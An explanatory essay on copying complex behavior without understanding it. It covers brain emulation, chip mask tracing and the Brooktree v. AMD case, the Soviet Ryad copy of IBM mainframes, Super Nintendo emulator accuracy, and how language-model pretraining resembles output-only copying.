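# Copying complex behavior without understanding it, from software porting to AI pretraining

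## What does it mean to copy behavior without understanding it?

Copying behavior without understanding it means making one system do what another does, without an explanation of how the original does it. Programmers face a simple version of this when they want to move a program from an old computer to a new one. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described two ways to do this in an interview with the science writer John Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*. They can watch the old program, guess how it works, and write new software based on that guess. Or they can write an emulator, a program that makes the new machine behave like the old one, so that the old software runs unchanged and they never have to read it.

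In the magazine *Extropy* (1994), Hanson imagined that computers reach the brain's capacity before anyone knows how to program them with human-level intelligence. In his scenario, neuroscientists by then have a good model of small units such as synapses and cells, but still don't know how the brain works on a larger scale. They could record each unit of a particular brain, along with its state and connections, and run them all on a computer. If the unit models were good enough, the computer would respond to inputs as that brain would. Hanson compared this to porting software, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it is written in.

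If the comparison holds, human-level machines could arrive before a theory of intelligence, and that changes how one forecasts them. In the talk *The Age of Em*, Hanson compared porting with two other routes, the slow accumulation of better software and a grand theory that makes everything easier. He had asked AI researchers with at least twenty years in the field how far it had moved toward human-level ability in that time. They typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way, which at a steady pace implies two to four centuries in total. He doubted that a grand theory would come. Porting a brain requires cheap computers, detailed scans and models of each type of cell, all of which he thought plausible within about a century. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, point out that forecasters can estimate the scanning resolution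 and computing power needed and ask when each will be affordable. They saw no comparable way to measure how far away AI in general is.

Language models have since made the figure of two to four centuries look badly wrong, and it is not obvious which of Hanson's three routes led to them.

Building a copy that works may still be a mistake. In a 2008 exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) republished in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky granted that duplicating the brain's parts would eventually produce intelligence, but objected that people who build an AI without understanding it have no grounds for predicting that it will behave well. Hanson answered that some systems may just be a mass of details, which people have to master as details. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an essay on the website for Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, holds that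 intelligence can be understood in principle but that the field is still far from doing so. For now, the practical questions are how far people can get without a theory of intelligence and what they can know about the result.

### What counts as the same behavior

A system's input-output behavior is what it does in response to each input, whatever happens inside it. Two systems are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input that matters. What matters depends on what the system is used for. Two calculators can differ in color, battery life and speed and still be equivalent for doing sums. But if a game's programmer relied on the slowness of an old processor to pace the action, then speed is part of the behavior, and a faster copy of the machine ruins the game by running it too fast. A specification states what a system must do, so a copier can also use it to work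 out what to ignore. Many copiers have no specification, or only a partial one, and have to guess which behavior matters.

Some systems do not give the same output twice, so a copy is equivalent to the original if it matches the spread of answers. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) discussed the differential analyser, a calculating machine with continuously moving parts and slightly inexact answers. A digital computer could not predict exactly the analyser's answer when asked for the value of π. But it could pick at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with the middle value most likely, and an interrogator would struggle to tell the two machines apart.

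A port is a program that someone has rewritten in another language or for another machine without changing its behavior. (Hanson uses "porting" more loosely, for any transfer that avoids designing the software afresh.) A person who ports by hand has to read the program and can misread it. An emulator avoids that risk but usually runs the program more slowly. An article in *ACM Queue*, a magazine for software engineers, describes an option between the two. A translator works through the old program and, instead of performing each instruction, writes new code that would perform it. According to the article, this translation is as faithful as emulation, because no person rewrites anything by hand, and is also faster and easier to modify.

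### Copying the parts, copying the outputs

Emulation rests on Turing's observation that one digital computer, with enough storage and speed and a suitable program for each case, can mimic any machine with distinct states. He called digital computers universal for this reason. His example was a wheel that clicks through three positions, with a lever that can stop it and a lamp that lights in one position. One table gives the next position for every combination of position and lever setting, and another gives the state of the lamp. The tables are enough for a person or a digital computer to predict the machine's behavior indefinitely, even if nobody knows what the wheel is for.

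Reproducing a system's parts and connections, so that the behavior follows without anyone understanding it, is component-level copying. Output-only copying is reproducing behavior from observed inputs and outputs, without access to the parts. A definition in Sandberg and Bostrom helps to make the difference exact. Let x(t) be the original's internal state at time t and I its input. The state changes by a rule f, and a second rule g produces the output:

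x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

The copy has its own state X and its own rules F and G. An output-only copier tries to match the original's outputs and accepts any F and G that do so. A component-level copier tries to make F the same as the original's f, apart from a relabeling of the states, and the outputs then match because the inner workings do. Sandberg and Bostrom call a match of outputs "simulation" and use "emulation" only for a match of inner workings.

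Copying a program from its outputs alone can be hopeless even when the program is tiny. Turing set up a program on the Manchester computer that used 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Collecting every reply instead, at two seconds each, would take roughly 600 million years, whereas someone with the program's text could copy it in an afternoon.

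Another obstacle remains however much time the observer has. *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a text from the University of Auckland, describes Moore's theorem that there is a machine whose starting state no experiment can determine, even though some series of inputs will tell apart any two of its internal states. Inputs change the machine's state, so a test that would separate one pair of states can destroy the evidence needed to separate another. Someone with many identical machines in the same starting state could run a different test on each, but this is impossible with a single machine. It is also impossible for someone watching a person or a company, since nobody can reset those and try again.

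Copying from outputs alone works when the behavior is regular enough for a sample to reveal the pattern, but Turing's program evidently had no pattern that an observer could find.

### Understanding one level and not another

What copying "without understanding" means depends on what the copier fails to understand. Someone who duplicates a chip may know how transistors work but have no idea what program will run on it. Someone writing an emulator has to know what every instruction does to the machine's memory, but can ignore why any program issues those instructions. A programmer who translates payroll software from one language to another needs to know both languages, but may never learn why the company pays a bonus in March. Ordinary programming, as Turing described it, requires the most understanding. To make a machine carry out a complex operation, the programmer asks a person who can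 do it how it is done and turns the answer into instructions, so the method fails if that person cannot explain it.

When Horgan asked why engineers should be able to emulate brains that scientists cannot explain, Hanson replied that explaining "isn't all or nothing". An engineer would need to know how each type of cell processes signals, but not why the arrangement works at higher levels. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise distinguish knowing how a piece of cortex is organized and responds from knowing why it is organized that way.

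Sandberg and Bostrom also concede that brain emulation cannot succeed without some functional understanding, because the copier has to recognize which data are relevant and know enough about the higher levels to test the result. Simpler copies require some understanding too. A computer emulator reproduces the bits in memory but not the voltages, and someone had to know that this is safe because digital circuits keep their logic separate from small electrical variations. They note that an emulator may have to model the electronics in detail to reproduce an analogue video effect. Choosing which level to copy means making an assumption about how the system works, and a copier who gets it wrong may reproduce every part at that level and still miss the behavior.

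### Why nobody can try every input

The obvious way to check a copy, comparing its output with the original's for every possible input, can take impractically long. A device that takes a 64-bit input, a string of 64 zeros and ones, has 2^64 possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10^19. At a billion tests a second, testing them all takes about 585 years. If the device takes two such numbers, as a multiplier does, the time rises to about 10^22 years. These figures assume the device has no memory. If earlier inputs can affect later outputs, the tester has to try sequences of inputs, and there are infinitely many of them.

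In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying all 2^54 pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its working life, but users needed every possible multiplication to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal errors but can never establish that there are none.

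If a copy agrees with the original on a billion inputs chosen at random, a tester can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than about three inputs in a billion. Over 2^64 possible inputs, that still allows some 55 billion failures. If they are scattered evenly, users will hardly ever meet one. But errors in real devices often cluster around special cases, and the bound holds only if users draw their inputs the way the tester did. A copy that passes a billion random tests can therefore fail on its first day of use if it is used only for special cases.

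Dijkstra's remedy was to stop treating the device as a black box and use its structure. A component-level copier can do this by checking each part, such as all four cases of a two-input logic gate. If all the parts and connections match, the whole will behave the same way, even though nobody has tested it as a whole. But small chances of error in each part compound. Dijkstra put the chance that a program of N components is correct at roughly P = p^N, where p is the chance that any one component is. With 1,000 components, each 99.9 percent likely to be right, P is about 37 percent. A component-level copier therefore needs either extremely reliable parts or an original that tolerates small errors in them. Hanson was relying on such tolerance when he wrote in *Extropy* that brain states are stable against small disturbances. An output-only copier has no parts to check and must rely on the sample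 of outputs.

### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a language model. Developers start with a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, and a vast body of text, much of it written by people. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the token that did come next more probable. After training on trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any kind of text, though nobody has written rules for how to do it.

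Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant or an agent. Developers train the network further on examples of good replies, on ratings of its answers, and on rewards for results that a computer can check, such as a program that passes its tests. The network still imitates the examples, but rewards reinforce whatever behavior produced them, which may be a method no person has ever used.

Pretraining resembles output-only copying in that the network receives what people wrote but has no access to the brains that produced it. Whether the resemblance holds up depends partly on what a network must learn to predict text well. Text is also one source of what humans already know. Hanson argued in the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that AI would have to inherit large chunks of that knowledge, and that raw data and a clever design would never be enough.

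We can compare pretraining with older kinds of copying by asking four questions. Did the copier have access to the parts, a specification, or only the behavior? What did somebody have to understand, and at which level? How did people check the copy when they couldn't try every input? Where did the copy fail? Failures are especially useful to study because they often reveal something the behavior depended on that the copier did not know to copy.

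## How were chips and mainframe computers copied, and what did the copiers need to know?

Manufacturers build a chip in layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer they use a mask, a kind of stencil, to control where they add or remove metal, insulating material or semiconductor. The masks record where the designers put the transistors and how they connected them, so a rival who can reconstruct the masks does not have to design the circuit.

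In the 1970s a rival could do this from a chip bought at the normal price. An engineer opened the package, photographed the top layer through a microscope, etched that layer away, photographed the one beneath, and carried on down to the silicon. Someone then traced the lines on the enlarged photographs and entered the tracings into a computer, just as a layout designer enters an original drawing. From that file the firm made new masks, and with the masks it manufactured chips. The people involved had to know how to etch a chip and how to run a chip factory. They did not need to know what the circuit computed, or why its designers had arranged it as they did. (Enthusiasts later photographed the 6502, a processor of the same period, and simulated it transistor by transistor.)

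The clearest evidence that some firms copied chips without understanding them is that they reproduced mistakes. *The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act* (Kasch, 1993), a law review article, describes two tiny transistors in Intel's 8086 processor that weren't connected to the rest of the chip. Intel's engineers had left them there after a last-minute repair, and the Japanese company NEC's 1980 version had them too. The chipmaker Mostek told Congress in 1979 that a competitor's copy of its memory chip included some small rectangles in one corner that did nothing. An engineer who understood the circuit would have known that these details were useless, but copying them was sensible for someone who didn't, because an idle transistor does almost no harm and leaving out one that matters ruins the chip.

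The designers of the Z80, a processor that the start-up Zilog began selling in July 1976, tried to exploit this way of working. They expected Japanese companies to copy the chip, so Federico Faggin and Masatoshi Shima built "traps" into the design. Lee (2024), in *The CPU That Will Never Die*, quotes a founder's recollection that a man from NEC arrived with four $100 bills to buy two chips while the staff were packing the first shipment. *Searching traps in Zilog Z80 CPU*, by Skorobogatov, shows why the traps were hard to find. Photographs of the chip with its metal removed show all the connections, but they don't distinguish a normal transistor from a depletion transistor, which conducts even when no voltage is applied to switch it on. To see the difference, Skorobogatov had to strip the chip down to the transistors and apply an etch that reacts to the impurities in the silicon. Someone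 tracing the photographs could therefore get every connection right and still build a chip that didn't work. According to Lee, the traps slowed NEC down but didn't stop it.

### What a copy cost

The most quoted figures on the cost of copying chips come from the House Judiciary Committee's *Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984* (1984), a report recommending a new law to protect chip designs. The committee wrote that a competitor could copy a chip's masks in several months for less than $50,000, while developing a new chip could cost up to $100 million. A year earlier, executives from Intel and Intersil had told the Senate that copying took three to six months and cost $50,000 to $100,000.

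Intel was leading the campaign for protection, and the committee used its figures to argue that copyists could undersell the firms that paid for the research. The committee also compared the cost of copying an ordinary chip with the cost of developing the most expensive ones. Copying did cost less than development, but a typical copier probably didn't save a factor of two thousand.

Chipmakers had earlier disagreed about whether they needed a law. At a 1979 hearing, several objected that a ban on copying might also outlaw reverse engineering, the common practice of taking a competitor's chip apart to learn how it works and then designing one that does the same job. An Intel lawyer later estimated that proper reverse engineering cost about a quarter as much as the original design. For a chip that cost $40 million to develop, that would be $10 million, a hundred times the highest estimate for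 tracing one. If the industry's estimates are roughly right, nearly all the cost of a legitimate second chip came from understanding the first and designing a new one.

Kasch doubts that one of the two published examples of piracy from the 1979 hearing was piracy. Toshiba had released a memory chip about a year and a half after Intel's, with the same floor plan. But a memory chip is mostly rows of identical cells, so designers have little choice of floor plan. Toshiba's array of cells was as wide as Intel's but not as tall, whereas photographic reduction would have shrunk both dimensions. Toshiba's chip also seemed to have two layers of metal where Intel's had one. Kasch was working from published photographs, so this evidence isn't conclusive. The other example, a Soviet copy of an Intel memory chip from 1974, was the same size as the original and did look traced.

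### Why tracing stopped working

According to Kasch, the technology had made tracing largely impractical by the time Congress passed the law in 1984. A set of masks works only with a suitable manufacturing process, and every factory's process is slightly different. Each process has its own design rules, often more than a hundred, which set limits such as the narrowest line the factory can reliably print and the smallest safe gap between two lines. If a firm uses another company's masks, the lines on its chips may break or run into each other.

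A copier can alter the shapes to fit its own factory, but this changes how fast signals travel. One part of the circuit may then change its output before another part has had time to store it. To find such errors, the copier has to simulate the timing, which ordinarily means working out the circuit from the shapes in the photographs. The copier also needs tests for the finished chips. Nobody can try every input, so designers judged a set of tests by simulating faults. They forced each point in the simulated circuit to 0 or 1 in turn and counted how many of these faults the tests caught. They considered 85 percent acceptable. This method required a diagram of the circuit.

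Smaller features made all of this harder. In 1983, making a typical memory chip took 7 masks and 132 process steps, and its smallest features were 2.5 micrometers wide. By about 1990, it took 20 masks and more than 450 steps, and the smallest features were 0.8 micrometers wide. Even with correct masks, a copier might need a long time to learn to make working chips cheaply.

Copiers did not need to fully understand a chip to copy it. Kasch calls it "barren copying" when a copier takes a competitor's layout and does only enough engineering to make it work. A copier who works back from the layout to the circuit diagram, and then to the logic, has more to redesign but also more freedom to improve the chip.

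Kasch may overstate the technical barrier. An Intel lawyer told Congress in 1979 that competitors' processes usually caught up within six months to two years, and that the competitors could then reproduce the chip. Some specialist companies analyzed popular chips and sold test programs for them, which spared copiers much of the work. Kasch also expected better design software to make crude copying possible again. It is also unclear how much the law reduced copying. Only one published case arose under it in its first eight years. That fits Kasch's view that tracing had become too difficult, but it also fits the prediction of Intel's president, Andrew Grove, that the certainty of protection would end most piracy.

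### How a court told copying from reverse engineering

The Act gives the owner of a set of masks ten years of protection, but it allows competitors to photograph and analyze a protected chip and use what they learn in an "original" design. The new chip may do exactly what the old one does and may even have a similar layout, as long as the layout is not substantially identical and the competitor has put real work into it. Tracing and reverse engineering both start with photographs of the chip, so Congress expected courts to look at what the competitor did with them. Witnesses said that an honest reverse engineer leaves a paper trail of circuit diagrams, trial layouts and simulations, which a pirate lacks.

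AMD, the defendant in the Federal Circuit's *Brooktree Corporation v. Advanced Micro Devices, Inc* (1993), had plenty of paperwork. Brooktree sold a chip that produced the colors on video displays. A memory cell of ten transistors, repeated more than six thousand times, covered about 80 percent of the chip's area. William Plants, an engineer at AMD, had the chip photographed in 1986 and concluded that each cell had eight transistors. For the next six months he tried and failed to design an eight-transistor cell. Early in 1987, with his supervisors pressing him to finish, he examined the chip again. He admitted in court that he then switched to ten transistors in Brooktree's arrangement and solved the problem in a week. Plants denied that he got the idea from the second look and attributed it to a job candidate he had interviewed. The candidate, who an AMD witness said was dead, did not testify.

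AMD argued that two and a half years of work and more than $3 million of spending proved that it had not simply copied. The jury found that AMD had infringed Brooktree's masks and several of its patents, and awarded Brooktree $26 million. The appeals court upheld the verdict. It held that a paper trail is evidence of independent effort but doesn't prove that a design is original. It also held that the jury could reasonably have decided that AMD's papers on the memory cell recorded only its failures. Brooktree's engineer had tried about six transistor arrangements before settling on one, while Plants, at AMD, had never considered an alternative to Brooktree's. He had even reproduced some 45-degree angles that came from Brooktree's design rules, and removed them only when AMD's production engineers told him they didn't suit AMD's process.

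The law allowed the two chips to do the same thing, so comparing their functions could not have settled the case. The jury needed to know how AMD had arrived at its layout. Plants's miscount also shows that copying from parts can fail because of a small error. He had access to the whole chip and months to work on it, but he failed because he missed two of the ten transistors in a cell.

### Ryad, a computer family copied largely from documents

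A mainframe is a large computer that serves a whole organization. In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of mainframes of different sizes that could run the same programs. The Soviet Union and its allies modeled their own family on it, known as Ryad or the Unified System, with model numbers beginning with ES. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reported that a senior Soviet official had leaked the decision to do this about ten years earlier, though the official history dated it to December 1969.

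In the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*, V. K. Levin, the engineer who led the pilot project, explained why IBM's computers were chosen as the model. Soviet computers of the mid-1960s had little software, and Levin recalls no serious attempt in the country to write a modern operating system, the software that manages a computer and runs other programs. IBM already had one, along with many programs for customers. In January 1967 a Soviet commission concluded that the new machines had to reproduce the structure of their model exactly, so that existing software would run. British and German machines were also candidates, but IBM's documentation was more complete, and ordinary Soviet bookshops sold translations of some of its manuals.

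Unlike someone tracing a chip, the Ryad designers had a specification. IBM's manuals described what each instruction had to do and let engineers choose the circuits. IBM relied on the same freedom to build small and large models that ran the same programs.

The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), a secret assessment released in 2007, concluded that public and proprietary technical documents had helped the Ryad developers more than the IBM machines they acquired and studied. This seems to have been mainly because Soviet factories could not make the same parts. IBM had built System/360 from hybrid circuits, which combine separate components in one package. Ryad used integrated circuits that worked at different speeds, so copying IBM's wiring exactly would have been of little use.

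The same difficulty affected the microcode, the lowest layer of software, which breaks each instruction into small steps for the circuits to perform. IBM had written it for the timing of its own hardware. According to the CIA, Soviet engineers may have tried to use it directly in the ES-1020, which may have caused the failures of the first machines in the early 1970s. They eventually wrote their own microcode for each model to produce the same results as IBM's instructions.

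Soviet engineers ran into a similar problem with individual chips. They started with circuit diagrams identical to those of a popular Texas Instruments series and used the same arrangement of pins. But American manufacturers added gold to selected parts of a chip to make its transistors switch off quickly. The Soviet factories apparently couldn't match this technique, so the engineers changed the design of their later chips, adding a transistor to reach a comparable speed.

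Relying on documents also had a drawback, because Western engineers had published more about what they hoped to achieve than about what had gone wrong. The ES-1050 used circuit boards with twelve layers, where American designers typically used no more than four for a similar number of components. The CIA thought the ES-1050's designers had probably read the many articles praising multilayer boards but missed that enthusiasm later faded, as manufacturers found that too many of the boards came out faulty. Some ES-1050s reportedly worked barely or not at all for long periods after installation.

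### Did the copies work?

Running IBM's software was the obvious way to test the copies. An East German ES-1040 loaded with an unmodified IBM operating system ran application programs without any problems, but Hungarian engineers failed to run a System/360 program on a Soviet ES-1020. The CIA also compared published figures and found that no Ryad model exactly matched any IBM model in its arithmetic and storage characteristics.

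Two trials can't establish how compatible the whole family was, and the CIA did not explain why the Hungarian attempt failed. The analysts judged that the ES-1040, which succeeded, followed System/360 more closely than the other early Ryad machines did, yet they found no Western source for its circuit board design or its way of handling instructions. Its East German designers had kept to IBM's specification, which mattered more for running programs than having the same parts, and had engineered the rest themselves with considerable skill.

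Western experts estimated that the Soviet bloc took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to develop them. Programmers had to deal with many small differences between the machines, and managers struggled to motivate them to do such tedious work. The programmers left the commands in English, so some computer operators had to work with a dictionary. The result was usable, but the Soviet programmers made no significant improvements to it. The CIA attributed this partly to a shortage of skilled people and partly to an incomplete understanding of why IBM had structured the systems as it did. Making the software run on a new machine took less understanding than developing it further would have.

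### Following IBM's next machine

By adopting IBM's architecture, the Soviet bloc also committed itself to following IBM's changes. In the early 1970s IBM's next computer family, System/370, popularized virtual memory, which lets a program use disk storage as if it were part of the computer's main memory. Ryad's designers could have added virtual memory to their existing machines in their own way, but those machines could not have run IBM's new operating systems, so they chose to do it IBM's way on new models. They also tried and failed to buy a general license for the new software. Meanwhile, IBM was moving more of its operating system into proprietary microcode, where outsiders could not easily read it. The CIA expected Soviet intelligence to respond by targeting IBM itself.

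The CIA estimated that Soviet-bloc computers were about seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s and forecast that the gap would grow. It expected the bloc's computers in the late 1980s to be comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which implies a lag of at least fifteen years. In an earlier report, *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, the CIA had already found the RYAD project at least three years behind schedule, although copying IBM was meant to save time and money.

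The forecast seems to have been right that the bloc would not catch up, but it is hard to say whether the gap grew as much as predicted. Levin gives no figure for the lag in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*. He is defending the project, so his admissions carry some weight. He recalls that the more powerful models took too long to develop, that production was repeatedly delayed, and that Ryad machines could not support a significant number of interactive terminal users until 1985–1987. By then personal computers were spreading, which he regards as the end of the classical Ryad era, and the comparison with IBM's mainframes was becoming less important.

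Critics of Ryad think that copying did lasting damage to Soviet computing. *RYAD*, a post on the discussion forum Scanalyst, describes the decision to copy as a tremendous blow to Soviet designers, who had to chase a fast-changing American product with components that were years behind. A forum post is weak evidence, but some of Levin's account supports it. Engineers in Armenia had built an original computer, the Nairi-3, which Levin calls the first Soviet machine of its generation. After 1975 its successor had a structure much like that of the PDP-11, an American minicomputer. The Soviet designer B. I. Rameev had also developed his own family of computers, and his institute took almost no part in the discussions about Ryad.

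Levin defends the project by arguing that compatibility with IBM gave Soviet users working software. He adds that it brought in international standards for tapes, disks and data coding, areas where earlier Soviet equipment had been noticeably inferior. He denies that it was a direct copy, because only the architecture came from IBM and Soviet engineers designed the hardware. The CIA's findings largely support him on this. Some original work also continued, and Levin praises the PS-2000 and PS-2100, two Soviet computers that were designed independently of Ryad and could not run its programs. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) described Ryad as in effect a reverse engineering of System/360, backward by Western and Japanese standards but of considerable technological and economic importance.

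The critics are probably right that Ryad narrowed what Soviet engineers could design, but copying can't explain the whole lag, because a computer with a Soviet architecture would have used the same slow and unreliable components. Its designers could have worked without waiting for IBM's next model, but they would have had to write the operating system and most other software themselves.

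## How do emulators reproduce a machine, and how is the copy checked?

The Ryad engineers built new hardware to run IBM's programs. An emulator does the same job in software, usually on a computer much faster than the original. Fayzullin's *How To Write a Computer Emulator* describes how a simple one works. The emulator stores the original machine's memory as a long list of numbers. It keeps a few more numbers for the registers, the small stores where the processor holds the values it is working on. One of these, the program counter, holds the address of the next instruction.

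The emulator then repeats a short loop. It fetches the number at that address and moves the program counter on by one. It decodes the number by looking it up in a table of instructions, then changes the stored registers and memory as the instruction requires. On the Super Nintendo, a game console from the early 1990s, the number 185 is the instruction to read an address from the next two numbers, add register Y to it, and copy the value at the resulting address into register A.

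The loop also has to keep time, so the emulator counts the cycles, or ticks of the processor's clock, that each instruction takes. In Fayzullin's example, the processor runs at 2.5 million cycles a second and the screen refreshes 50 times a second, so each picture lasts 50,000 cycles. If the picture has 256 lines, each line lasts about 195 cycles. The emulator pauses the program at that interval to draw the next line.

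A console's chips run at the same time, but an emulator typically runs them in turn, letting each catch up with the others. *Schedulers* (Near, 2020) describes a way to tell which chip is behind. Near, also known as byuu, wrote the Super Nintendo emulators bsnes and higan. The Super Nintendo's main processor runs at 21,477,272 cycles a second and its audio processor at 24,576,000. The emulator keeps one counter for the pair, subtracting 24,576,000 for every cycle of the main processor and adding 21,477,272 for every cycle of the audio processor. Over a full second, the two sums cancel. The counter is zero when both chips have reached the same moment, negative when the audio processor is behind, and positive when the main processor is behind.

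### What accuracy costs

An emulator's accuracy depends heavily on how often it switches between chips. Near's *Cooperative Threading* (2019) compares two designs. The first executes a whole instruction, draws a whole line, or produces a whole sound sample at a time, which makes it fast and about as accurate as emulators from the late 1990s. The second executes one cycle of an instruction, draws one pixel, or completes one of the 32 stages of a sound sample at a time, which can take tens of millions of switches per second of play.

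Accurate emulators need much faster processors than early emulators did. According to Near's article *Accuracy takes power* (Ars Technica, 2011), Nesticle emulated the Nintendo Entertainment System on a 25 MHz computer, while accurate emulators of that console needed 800 MHz to 1.6 GHz. For the Super Nintendo, Near's bsnes needed 2 to 3 GHz, while ZSNES, an emulator from 1997, could run some games at full speed on a 233 MHz processor, according to Ars Technica's *"Super ZSNES" is a stab at a modern SNES emulator* (2026). *Accuracy takes power* opens with a larger gap, saying that 1990s emulators could run games for either console at 25 MHz while accurate ones may need up to 3 GHz, or 120 times the clock speed. ZSNES is a fairer baseline for the 3 GHz figure, because the 25 MHz figure is for Nesticle, which emulated the older and simpler console.

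More accurate emulation raised the required clock speed roughly tenfold for the Super Nintendo and by a factor of 32 to 64 for its predecessor, the Nintendo Entertainment System. The amount of computation grew by even more, because newer processors also do more in each cycle.

Knowing more about the machine can reduce the computation an emulator needs. The Super Nintendo's main processor and audio processor share only a small region of memory, so an emulator can let one run ahead until it reads from that region. Near found that bsnes then had to synchronize the two only a few thousand times a second instead of millions. Near had also expected that drawing the picture pixel by pixel would make bsnes 200 to 300 percent slower, but Near's *State of Emulation III* (2010) reports that the finished feature slowed it by about 40 percent.

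*Emulation Accuracy* (2017), an article from the mGBA emulator project, reports that much of the community long considered ZSNES good enough. It was wildly inaccurate, but most popular games worked. In the opening of one Zelda game, ZSNES ran the processor more than 40 percent too fast, so a spinning animation finished early, but few people would notice without a real console beside them.

### Two faults that single games exposed

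*Speedy Gonzales* is an obscure Super Nintendo game that takes two or three hours to finish and has no way to save progress. In stage 6-1, the player has to press a switch to complete the level. For years, pressing it froze the game in every emulator.

Near traced the fault to a mistake in the game. The program repeatedly reads from an address that has no memory behind it until it gets a particular value. On a real console, such a read returns whatever value the processor last handled. Eventually a read comes just after another part of the hardware has transferred data, which happens to leave the right value behind, and the game continues. The game's programmers presumably never noticed the mistake. Someone writing an emulator only from a description of how the console should behave would have no reason to reproduce this effect, but the game can't be finished without it.

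Nobody noticed the second fault because the game seemed to work. *Air Strike Patrol* briefly changes the screen's brightness partway across several lines to draw a shadow under the player's plane, which shows where bombs will land. Emulators that drew a whole line at a time gave each line a single brightness, so the shadow disappeared. This made aiming harder, but players could still finish the game.

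Three years earlier, in *State of Emulation II* (2007), Near had announced that bsnes ran every known commercial game with no known bugs. Near wrote that drawing pixel by pixel would not fix any games, because they all worked already. bsnes had both of these faults at the time, but testers had gone through the entire library, except cartridges with extra processors, without reporting either.

### Why nobody can verify a perfect emulator

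In the same article, Near argued that no one can verify that an emulator is perfect, bsnes included, even if a thousand people play through every game ever released. The players might never trigger some event in a game, and the emulator might mishandle a feature that no existing game uses, which playing could not reveal. The most an author can honestly report is that people have tested all the known software and that the author has fixed every bug they found.

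This is the difficulty Dijkstra described with his multiplier, but it is worse for an emulator's author, because Dijkstra knew the right answer to every multiplication and nobody has a complete description of what a Super Nintendo does. When an emulator does something odd, only a real console can show whether the oddity is a fault. In *Super Bonk*, for instance, the hero gets stuck near a wall during a demonstration. He also gets stuck on most real consoles, so an accurate emulator has to reproduce the failure.

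Near therefore distinguished compatibility from accuracy. An emulator is compatible if the known software runs on it, and accurate if it behaves as the hardware does, even in ways no software depends on. A developer can improve compatibility without improving accuracy. If one game crashes because the emulator's timing is wrong, the developer can make the emulator recognize that game and speed up the processor for it, leaving the timing wrong for everything else.

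*Uniracers* shows how hard the two can be to separate. The game writes to the memory for moving objects while the console is drawing the screen, which programmers were not supposed to do. On a real console the data always ends up at one particular address, and in 2007 nobody knew why. Near could send such writes to an arbitrary address, which would break the game, or to the one the game relied on, and neither choice was more accurate. After asking bsnes's supporters, Near chose the address that made the game work and called the result a hack. By 2010 researchers had worked out what the hardware was doing, and Near removed the hack.

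Inaccurate emulators can also affect new software. In *Why Accuracy Matters* (2011), Near describes a website with more than a thousand fan-made versions of *Super Mario World*, about half of which didn't run on a real Super Nintendo. Their creators had added music with a tool that had been tested on an emulator that handled echoes incorrectly. On a real console, the echo data overwrote the sound program and crashed the game. The emulator had in effect replaced the console as the specification for these games, so correcting the emulator would break them.

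Instead of fixing emulation bugs one game at a time, Near wrote small test programs and ran them on a real console. A program could perform an operation at a chosen cycle, record the result, and repeat this for every cycle in a range. The emulator had to give the same results. Near's *Edge of Emulation* (2020) credits this method with making emulation of the main and audio processors nearly perfect.

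The method worked badly on the two video chips, which send their pictures straight to the television, where a program on the console can't read them. The chips also copy settings into internal storage at unknown moments while drawing each line. From a scrolling effect in one racing game, Near could deduce that one of these copies happens before cycle 40, but not exactly when. If the emulator copied too early, it might break another game, and retesting more than 3,500 titles after each guess wasn't practical. Near compared the problem to solving 2x + y = 120, where x = 30 and y = 60 works, but so does x = 10 and y = 100. The video chips have hundreds of such unknowns.

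Clock speeds also vary between consoles, and 404 Media's *Super Nintendo Hardware Is Running Faster as It Ages* reported that the sound hardware speeds up slightly over the decades. The highest measurement was about 0.6 percent above the design speed, according to Notebookcheck. In *State of Emulation V* (2019), Near judged that real consoles differed from one another almost as much as the best emulators differed from a console. It is therefore unclear what a perfect emulator would match, but this variation doesn't excuse the errors in emulating the video chips, which Near still wanted to fix. Near thought the best hope was to monitor the signals on the chips' pins, which would show what the chips fetched from memory and when, but would not directly reveal what they stored internally. To see that, someone would have to photograph the chips at high magnification and copy them transistor by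 transistor.

### Copying a processor from photographs

Three enthusiasts, James, Silverman and Silverman, had already done this for the 6502, a processor from 1975 that sold for $25. Versions of it ran the Apple II, the Atari 2600 and the Nintendo Entertainment System. *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* explains how they photographed the surface of the chip, stripped it down to the silicon, and photographed it again. They traced the features in the photographs as about 20,000 shapes. Software then used a few simple rules about which shapes touch or overlap to turn the tracing into a list of transistors and connections.

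The team made only eight errors while tracing and caught them all as they worked. The model ran correctly as soon as they finished, without the long debugging that earlier projects had needed. Cox (2011), in *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, adds that they copied the Atari's video chip in the same way and ran real Atari games on the two models together. According to *Archaeology* magazine, another enthusiast loaded the list of connections into a programmable chip, connected the chip to an old Atari 2600, and played games.

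Someone writing an ordinary 6502 emulator has to find out what every instruction does, including those the manual doesn't mention. The Visual 6502 team instead simulated each transistor as a switch. They didn't need a list of instructions, because what the instructions did, documented or not, followed from how the transistors were wired.

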